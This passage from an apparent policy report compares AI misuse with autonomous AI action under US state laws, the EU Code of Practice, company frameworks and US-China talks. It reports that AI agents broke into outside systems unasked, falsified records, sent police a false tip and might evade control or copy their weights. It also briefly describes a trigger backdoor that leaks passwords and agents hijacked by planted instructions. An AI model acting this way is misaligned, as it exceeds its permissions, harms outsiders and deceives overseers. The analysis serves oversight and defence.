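Early access lets defenders use a dangerous capability before attackers can get it. A hospital group could use a new model to find and repair weaknesses in its network before gangs could get a comparable model. The repairs would also protect the hospital from an AI agent that attacked without being told to.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan support this approach with the history of fuzzers, programs that look for flaws in software by feeding it many unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long been able to test software on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier arrival of internet worms went much less smoothly, and that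 for a while even teenagers could bring down major websites. Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers in cybersecurity and may continue to for some time.

AISI estimates that the head start may last only months before an open-weight model has the same cyber capability. That may be long enough for a browser company that updates its software every few weeks. But according to Hendrycks and colleagues, some power and water systems go years without software fixes, because operators cannot interrupt them or the software's developer has gone out of business. Their operators would learn about weaknesses early but might still be unable to fix them in time.

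Vendors also have to decide who counts as a defender. Kapoor and Narayanan consider Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organisations, important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies also need help. Even a well-known technology company can be left out. A software executive says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that Hugging Face used open models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it had no access to sufficiently capable closed ones. Restricting open models without widening early access could therefore leave some victims worse off.

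Early access may also increase the autonomous threat. A defender's agent needs to be good at breaking into systems, and its filters against cyberattacks may have to be turned off for this work. Several of the tests from which agents went on to attack outsiders in 2026 were run under these conditions. Each new participant needs to isolate and monitor its agents at least as well as the organisations running those tests should have done.

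### Non-proliferation or resilience

These policies belong to two broader strategies. Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit who can obtain dangerous AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to be able to withstand its use. They would place most defences where harm would occur, such as email filters that catch fraudulent messages and suppliers that refuse dangerous orders.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for deterrence, non-proliferation, and domestic economic and military strength. To keep chips from rogue actors, sellers would need a licence that records each chip's owner and location, and chips could stop working if moved to an unauthorised country. Deterrence is meant to stop reckless state projects before they lose control of their AI, through sabotage first and physical strikes as a last resort.

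*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that threatening to sabotage rival AI projects risks military escalation. Advanced AI projects may be able to find and repair their own security flaws, making cyber sabotage much harder. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, which would risk nuclear war. The objection is serious and exposes another trade-off, because excellent security keeps a model away from terrorists but also removes the less violent ways of stopping a dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this and recommend security that would stop terrorists and disloyal employees but not the most capable states.

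*AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that non-proliferation can last. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and training costs keep falling. In their 2026 essay, they call non-proliferation "brittle", since one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it, and they think it can gain a few months at most. They also worry that it would restrict liberty. Nuclear non-proliferation has needed inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI and expect governments to need ever stricter controls over what people may build and publish.

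Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced chips are a bottleneck, and cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its test scores. This is a good argument about groups that want to train a frontier model, but it applies less well to a gang that downloads a trained one, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay was also too optimistic about autonomous systems. It called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero. They argued that a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would never get more important work, because its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. The incidents of 2026, some of which developers took months to notice, weakened that argument, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly conceded in September. The AI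 Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their assumption that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it spreads quickly, institutions will have less time to become resilient.

Some proponents of open releases and more competition among AI developers accept that these policies might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They propose to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. A government can reverse a subsidy or a regulation, but it cannot recall an openly released model and could only prevent the next release.

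In practice, the strategies conflict less than they seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues say that non-proliferation is not a permanent solution but gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. The case for restriction seems strongest in biology, because a new disease could spread faster than anyone could develop a vaccine, and few people need an open-weight model with expert virology skills. The case is weaker for software, where defenders need the same capability as attackers and can often repair a flaw quickly.

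### Measures that work against both threats

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that social and legal measures conflict less often than technical ones. If developers raced less intensely, for example, they would have more time to test for both misuse and misalignment. Several more specific measures also have supporters both among people concerned with misuse and among those concerned with misalignment.

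Securing a closed model's weights makes it harder for criminals to steal the model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several layers of security, including restricting access to the employees who need it and watching for insiders who might publish the weights out of conviction. These measures don't protect a model whose weights are already public, but users can at least check that they have the right file. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend cryptographic signatures for this, because testing may not reveal a backdoor. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor into an open-weight model from Alibaba using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the trigger appeared in its input, the model output a software project's passwords.

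Companies that make DNA to order can check each request for dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious customers. The check works the same way whether the order comes from a terrorist, a terrorist's AI agent or an agent acting on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the system. Screening protects only against attacks that depend on a supplier that screens, so a company that skips the check makes other companies' screening less effective.

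Patching software would have helped in both hospital cases. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest extending bug bounties, which pay people who report security flaws, beyond technology companies to organisations such as schools and hospitals. If a flaw can't be repaired quickly, an organisation may need to isolate the system from the internet, which is inconvenient but stops many attacks, whether a person or an AI system starts them.

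Incident reports help only if they reach defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to share information about security incidents with one another and the government. Narayanan and Kapoor support mandatory reporting of harmful events and legal protection for whistleblowers. They point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news stories, which give a selective picture. If the delivery company reported the password its agent had used, the supplier could change it before a gang found it too.

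## How laws and company safety policies cover the two threats

The main laws on frontier AI cover both misuse and autonomous action, but unevenly. Three American states require a developer to report an AI-assisted attack only in narrow circumstances, which depend partly on how closely a person supervised the agent. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for a report on a serious breach regardless of who directed it. Company policies tend to describe dangerous help for human attackers more precisely than dangerous conduct by a model.

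### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered both threats in one definition. It defined "dual-use foundation models" as general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain CBRN weapons, enable powerful automated cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

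The definition depended on what a model could do, so a company could have to give the government information before anyone had misused the model or it had misbehaved. Companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, including whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain and whether it could copy itself.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but part of it survives in state law. Illinois applies its frontier AI rules to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces that figure to the order's reporting threshold.

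### The definition that three states share

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. New York passed a rather different law in 2025, then replaced it with one close to California's, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so as of December 2026 only California's applies.

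All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
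- evade the control of its developer or user

The weapons clause is mainly about misuse, and the evasion clause is mainly about autonomous action. The supervision clause covers some of each, because it depends on whether people supervised the agent, whatever they intended. A gang that gives its agent a target and leaves it alone for a weekend has probably not supervised it meaningfully. The spies who used Claude in 2025 approved each escalation, which looks like meaningful intervention even though AI did most of the work.

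Read literally, the definition would exclude a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage if the gang supervised its agent throughout, which is a strange result for a law concerned with catastrophe. The fact that criminal law already applies to people who direct attacks does not seem to justify the exclusion. Criminal law applies equally to people who help terrorists build weapons, yet the weapons clause covers that help regardless of supervision.

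California's legislature seems to have had a broader aim. Its findings mention "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give AI-enabled hacking as an example, with no condition about supervision. A court might use the findings to interpret an unclear definition, but the findings themselves create no duties. New York's equivalent finding mentions only catastrophic risks in general.

The list of crimes is also hard to apply to an agent, because murder and theft depend on the offender's state of mind. A court would have to imagine a human doing what the agent did and decide what that person would have intended. If an agent broke into a hospital's systems and shut down patient records to free computing capacity, and patients died, the equivalent human crime might be manslaughter, which is not on the list. The intrusion could still qualify as a cyberattack, but a fatal accident with an AI-controlled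 robot might not qualify under this clause.

The evasion clause can apply even if no crime has occurred, and even if a human acted maliciously. It would cover an agent that someone deliberately released and could no longer recall. It is less clear whether it covers a model that a criminal has altered to stop it from refusing requests, since that model no longer operates within its developer's limits but still follows its user's instructions.

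The three laws also exclude harm caused by information that people can already get in similar form from sources other than foundation models. This resembles the comparison with a search engine in uplift trials. A developer cannot excuse dangerous help by pointing out that a rival's model gives it too, so Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 would not show that the exclusion applies.

### Duties before anything goes wrong

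The duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as large and must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. In California, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months.

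These are probably the most useful provisions on autonomous action, because almost all the known break-ins of 2026 happened during training or testing. But the laws do not define internal use, and a company might argue that a test by an outside partner does not count as internal use.

Illinois delays its framework requirement until January 2028, when large developers will also need an independent audit every year. California and New York do not require annual independent audits. Penalties in Illinois can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York has the same limits, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

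Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones face a penalty for failing to report. Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties, and none of the three laws gives victims a new right to sue. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible, which could be a criminal or careless customer.

None of the three laws imposes duties on a company that only uses an agent. The delivery company could keep using its route-planning agent after the hospital outage without filing anything under these laws.

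### What developers must report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

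Only the deception rule can apply before someone is hurt or the damage passes $1 billion, and it doesn't cover deception during a test designed to produce it. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

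The Hugging Face break-in probably did not meet California's definition. Nobody was hurt, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and the outside investigators thought the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents' falsified records arguably counted as deception, but to meet the definition, the agents must also have subverted OpenAI's controls and revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic's intrusions and the false tip to Philadelphia police seem even further from the definition. Although the legislature wanted prompt notice of "ongoing and emerging risks", the law probably did not require reports on some of the clearest warnings of its first year.

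An early text of New York's RAISE bill, published by the State Senate, went further. It covered a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The rule required neither an injury nor a malicious human, and the behavior it covered resembled the uninstructed action in the federal agencies' later voluntary guidance. It would have fit the break-ins of 2026 much better than the present wording does.

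New York dropped the rule when it adopted California's definitions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states now define catastrophic risk identically. Readers can easily miss the change because commentary on the earlier version is still available. For example, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* includes autonomous behaviour in its description of a reportable incident.

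Employees may reveal some of what the reporting rules miss. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks if they have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger to the public. No one needs to have been injured, but the danger must come from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, unless the employee is reporting a violation of the law itself.

### The EU's Code of Practice

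The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements.

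The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, specifies four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess all four and repeat their precautions until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The state laws require a developer to explain its approach to risk, but they don't require it to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing a model.

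The entries on weapons and cyber offence both mention lower barriers for malicious actors. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, because people might be unable to direct a model reliably but still find it easy to switch off.

The Code also treats a model's propensities, separately from its capabilities, as possible sources of risk. These include power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person would have in the same position. Lawlessness describes the route-planning agent well, and an evaluator could test for it without establishing knowledge or intent.

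Human attackers are easier to specify than AI systems. For the purpose of protecting model weights, the Code describes a hostile non-state group as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and substantial attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Its definition of insider threats includes AI models that copy their own weights, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. The Code gives no comparable measure of an AI insider's abilities, so a security team has to estimate what its own model could do.

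#### Reports that do not depend on the culprit

The reporting deadlines depend mainly on the harm. A provider has two days to report if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The same rules apply whether a gang directed the model or the model acted on its own.

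The first report must describe the chain of events and the model's involvement. An analysis of the root cause, including the inputs the model received, can follow. This order suits cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the culprit is unknown at first.

The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, so it is better suited than the state laws to incidents in testing. But the reporting deadline starts only when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. Anthropic discovered in August that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January, and a five-day limit would not have made the company look sooner. The Code also requires providers to look for incidents, for example in police and media reports, but these are of little use if the victim has not noticed the incident either.

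Reports under the Code go to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. Reports under the state laws also go to officials. Neither the Code nor the state laws require the developer to tell the victim, although other laws, such as data-protection rules, sometimes do.

### One intrusion with different causes

Suppose an agent that runs on a large developer's frontier model breaks into the hospital group's network and shuts down the patient records. The agent causes less than $1 billion in damage and steals no model weights, and the developer knows about the intrusion. The table shows whether the shared state definitions would require the developer to report the intrusion.

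| Who directed the agent? | No injuries | Two deaths | Sixty deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang that approved every stage | No | No | Probably not |
| A gang that left it unsupervised | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Nobody | Only if the deception rule applies | Probably, if this is "loss of control" | Yes |

An incident can therefore require a report even if no malicious human is involved, and in some cases a malicious human's involvement makes a report less likely. If two people die, whether a report is required depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the laws don't define. RAND's broad definition might cover the uninstructed intrusion, but a definition that required control to be very hard to regain would not if the hospital's engineers had shut the agent down on Monday.

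Under the EU's Code, the cause would make no difference. If the breach was serious, the provider would have five days to report it, even if no one was injured. Deaths or irreversible damage to the hospital's systems would have separate deadlines.

The EU's approach seems better for early warning, because a developer does not have to establish who gave the order before reporting. But it could also bring in many reports of ordinary crime, since criminals already use AI for many intrusions. Officials would have to search these reports for the few cases in which an agent acted alone. California avoids that burden but risks receiving almost no reports. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary, which should show how often developers think the definition applies.

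California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's rule for reporting these incidents. The federal reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer that chose to follow the designated document would break state law if it then failed to comply, even if the document were voluntary at federal level.

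### Two federal bills

Members of Congress have also proposed national rules, with different priorities. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created a Commerce Department office to guard against the use of frontier models in CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

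In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced models to join before release. Stix and colleagues list the bill with SB 53 and the EU's Code among the legal texts that address loss of control. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario is unusually broad, including systems that act against their instructions or beyond their intended scope as well as those that resist being shut down. The bill also covers foreign adversaries' use of AI as a weapon.

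This difference would affect what examiners looked for. Under Romney's bill, they would have had good reason to test whether the route-planning model could break into a server, because a criminal might use that ability, but much less reason to test whether it would do so unasked. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill gives them a reason to test for unasked break-ins too, but it defines loss of control so broadly that a minor failure to follow instructions could count. Examiners would still need some way to distinguish minor failures, such as booking the wrong van, from serious ones, such as taking over a hospital's computers.

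### Which company thresholds concern attackers

California's law gives company policies some legal force, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. The company still writes the framework and can change it without the state's approval, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework illustrate how developers have divided the two threats. Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 thresholds show how they approached the problem at the time but may not match their current rules.

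| 2025 framework | Thresholds for malicious users | Thresholds for the model's own conduct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help that enables people with basic training to create known biological or chemical threats; automated cyberattacks on defended targets | Ability to speed up or automate AI research; self-replication and undermining safeguards were research topics without full thresholds |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to make and use CBRN weapons | Ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which required a written case about misalignment |
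| Google DeepMind | Help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation that adds severe harm | An exploratory approach to models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control |

The weapons thresholds are the most precise. OpenAI and Anthropic described the person who receives the help and the task that person completes, so researchers can at least design a trial with a clear aim. The trial may still be slow and its result uncertain, as happened in the laboratory study with novices.

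Cyber thresholds apply more evenly to both threats, as OpenAI accepted when GPT-6 Astra reached its "Critical" level in 2026.

To judge the threat from a model's own conduct, OpenAI and Anthropic relied mostly on its ability to do AI research. This ability is a sensible warning sign for Good's intelligence explosion, and a company that depends on AI systems to do its research has more to lose if they are misaligned. But it is a poor indicator of the behaviour seen in 2026, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 sending the police a false tip, which did not require skill at AI research.

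Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* says that decision-makers still lack a shared understanding of "loss of control" that they can act on, even though the term appears in some companies' policies and system cards. Two companies could therefore both promise to prevent loss of control but watch for quite different events.

A company could set a threshold for propensity, for example by promising not to release a model that attacks outsiders in more than a stated share of test runs. AISI's simulations show that researchers can measure such a rate, but it depends heavily on the test. A useful promise would therefore need to specify the instructions, the safeguards and the number of runs, and account for models that recognise when they are being tested. The attorney general could also enforce such a specific promise more easily under California's law, which gives companies a reason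 to keep their wording vague.

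## How governments' priorities have shifted since 2023

Governments named both threats in 2023 and 2024, emphasised misuse in 2025, and paid more attention to autonomous action after the agent incidents of 2026. Their public statements have changed more than their work. Researchers at the British institute kept studying loss of control after ministers stopped talking about it, and the renewed concern in Washington has so far led mainly to voluntary measures.

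### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm through "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not say whether misuse or control problems were worse, or distinguish private attackers from governments.

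The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, signed by 27 countries and the EU, was more specific and gave two examples of severe risk. A model might help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The statement referred to a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, which gave officials grounds to examine both what a model can do and what it tends to do. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

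The ministers also hoped to develop proposals for risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The French hosts gave more attention to investment and economic opportunity, and the final statement contained no thresholds. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, while China signed. The British government complained, among other things, that the statement did not deal adequately with national security, so its refusal did not mean that it had lost interest in the dangers.

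### New names for the British and American institutes

A few days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. All of these examples involve a human offender. The government also promised a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

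Britain's AISI continued its work on controlling autonomous systems after its change of name, though the announcement alone might suggest otherwise. The change came with more work on crime and none on bias. Two months later, AISI published RepliBench, its tests of the skills for self-replication, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for outside research on alignment. In 2026 it measured how often models attack outsiders without being asked, and reported the failures in its own tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists that incident report among the signs that agents exceed their tasks.

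The United States went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for backdoors. At the time, concentrating on demonstrable risks favoured work on misuse, because criminals were already using AI, whereas the evidence that an agent might attack outsiders on its own came mostly from experiments.

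Some of the centre's work still concerned the behaviour of agents. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The methods of this work are close to those of research on control, but it concerns a human adversary. Under the definition US agencies adopted a year later, a hijacked agent counts as instructed.

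America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, named mainly cyberattacks and weapons as risks. But it also told DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on methods for understanding and controlling AI systems, because the armed forces cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. The plan also called for better responses to AI incidents. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, presented its 2026 workshop on incident management as part of carrying out the plan.

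Public evidence of continued work on loss of control is therefore stronger for the British institute than for the American one. According to MeriTalk, by autumn 2026 the American centre had its third name in about three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name only follows the administration's new terminology and is not evidence of what the centre researches.

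### What changed in Washington in 2026

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 made officials worry about how well a model could attack computer networks. The incidents that came to light starting in July made them worry about what a model might do without instructions.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in May that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue talks with China on AI. He said the new administration took a much more hands-off view and showed little interest, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". Officials told the newspaper that alarm in Washington and Beijing about the AI model Mythos had prompted discussions about an emergency channel. They described Mythos mainly as a cyberweapon.

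In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cybersecurity reviews of frontier models before release. By early September the government had not published the criteria, according to The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*. The criteria matter because a review of hacking ability alone would not measure a model's propensity to use that ability. A review shortly before release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test.

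The incidents may have influenced NIST's plans. The slides in NIST's *AI Incident Management* show that when the agency introduced its project on incidents in the spring, it proposed one workstream on attacks on AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction together. In the later report on the workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, NIST also planned a separate document on agents' unintended actions. That plan matches the October guidance on control incidents.

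Within about five months, uninstructed action by AI systems went from being part of a broad category to having its own federal guidance. The incidents are the obvious explanation, although NIST had begun considering autonomous agents before July. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans a task group on monitoring and containing agents but has set no deadlines for the remaining work.

#### The accord and the calls to slow down

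On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor could in principle check a company's precautions against both threats, but how much this achieves will depend on whether the company has made commitments precise enough to audit.

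Others wanted the companies to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories, with ongoing access to training. Checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, said such an evaluator would have the same access as an employee. This would be a considerable improvement on the six days that outside investigators spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI also called for a slower pace.

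By November, some demands went much further. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might not keep control of systems vastly more capable than themselves. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her demand is mainly about loss of control, but a pause would also delay new AI tools that criminals could use.

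#### Continued opposition to binding limits

The administration accepted more of the warnings than it had in 2025, but not the case for compulsory rules. At a meeting of G20 ministers around the start of September, US officials urged other governments not to create rules for AI. China signed the resulting Carolina Principles, which discourage AI-specific regulation, even though it already has such regulation.

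In November, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, he also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. The day before, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had called the lack of global governance an enormous risk.

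Trump sounded more open to rules after meeting Xi. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also announced that they had agreed on some joint guardrails. These remarks are compatible with his opposition to global regulation if he meant a few rules that the two countries would choose for themselves. But he did not specify any, so it is not yet clear whether his policy has changed.

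### Why the Geneva talks failed

The United States and China have discussed both threats with each other, so their talks offer the clearest comparison of the two. Xi and Biden authorised talks on the dangers of AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and the talks began in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls on advanced chips.

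Sullivan gives two reasons. Chinese officials tend to suspect that any American proposal to limit a technology is a trap. They were also less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence was coming, so misalignment and loss of control seemed abstract and not very relevant to China, where companies focused on using AI in industry.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Chinese experts were so unconcerned. He says that they follow American research closely and that China has fallen behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal. A Chinese document supports part of his view. In September 2024, four months after the Geneva talks, a national standards committee published the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself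 and try to take control from people. The Chinese negotiators may have considered the danger remote, or they may have been reluctant to discuss it with a government that was restricting China's access to chips.

The newspaper's account of Geneva also comes largely from one side, since all the former officials it names are American. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant in unofficial talks on AI, blames different views of the threat and approaches to policy, as well as the change of administration in Washington.

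The two governments did reach one agreement that year. In Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls this largely symbolic, while Sullivan thinks it showed the two countries could agree on something related to AI. The agreement applied to the governments' own weapons, so it did not address terrorists or runaway AI agents.

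### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. In this "Track II" dialogue, experts meet unofficially and can discuss ideas their governments are not ready to endorse. In a set of essays that seems to predate the summer's incidents, four participants considered whether the United States and China could cooperate against AI misuse by non-state actors.

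Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, argues that both governments have an interest in protecting their infrastructure and public from such attacks, however fiercely they compete. American and Chinese companies also make most of the leading models, so the two countries could achieve a lot without anyone else. He considers biological weapons particularly worrying and makes three proposals:

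- common safety guidelines for models, including limits on dangerous cyber, chemical and biological output, so that an attacker cannot simply switch to the less restrictive country's models
- exchange of information about people who try to misuse AI, including their prompts, methods and likely aims
- emergency communication channels, which could help if a private group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other

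The emergency channel would help with both threats because, as the players in RAND's crisis exercise found, a government needs to know whether its rival ordered an attack before it can choose a response.

Chan's guidelines would be harder to apply because limits on output have little effect on open-weight models. The guidelines would therefore also need to address the release of weights, a much more sensitive subject for Beijing.

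#### The participants' doubts

Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's ideas but doubts that they are enough. Weapons inspectors can look for a missile site or a reactor, but laboratories and computers are harder to recognize by sight. Governments have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. He recommends screening people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis tools and encouraging scientists to watch for suspicious work by their peers. He thinks such measures will succeed only if the major powers stop preparing to use the same technologies against each other, and he urges China and Taiwan to find a settlement. Cooperation against terrorists will not happen soon if it has to wait for that settlement.

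Qi Haotian, from the Chinese delegation, thinks cooperation is achievable if it deals with specific dangers, avoids ideology, begins with small steps, and leaves room for economic development. He would start with measures such as parallel safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and joint discussion of scenarios. He opposes broad limits on the spread of AI, which he fears would hold back poorer countries. He also questions how far states and non-state actors can be separated, because companies, researchers and open-source software cross both national borders and the line between public and private.

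His condition about development might rule out limiting the release of the most capable open-weight models, the measure that would most hinder a well-informed attacker. It would still allow more targeted steps, such as filtering the biological data used in training.

Zheng doubts that two countries are enough. He points out that nuclear non-proliferation relied on control of scarce materials, on duties that states imposed on their own companies and citizens, and on a firm consensus against nuclear terrorism. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks controls on materials would help much less with AI. If only the United States and China tightened their rules, attackers would look for the least regulated systems elsewhere. He wants the two governments to agree on "red lines" first and then take them to the United Nations.

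Zheng also gives the clearest reason for starting with misuse, which is that the two governments could try to keep dangerous capabilities from third parties without restraining their own AI development. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the Track II dialogue for seven years, discusses a similar overlap in the two countries' concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks in Brookings' *From Geneva*.

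### The incident channel

When the US and Chinese governments prepared to resume official talks in the late summer of 2026, their positions had partly reversed since Geneva. The United States wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that laboratories in both countries might "police themselves" and share information. China's cyberspace regulator warned publicly about extreme risks of losing control of AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese officials had also expressed concern about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

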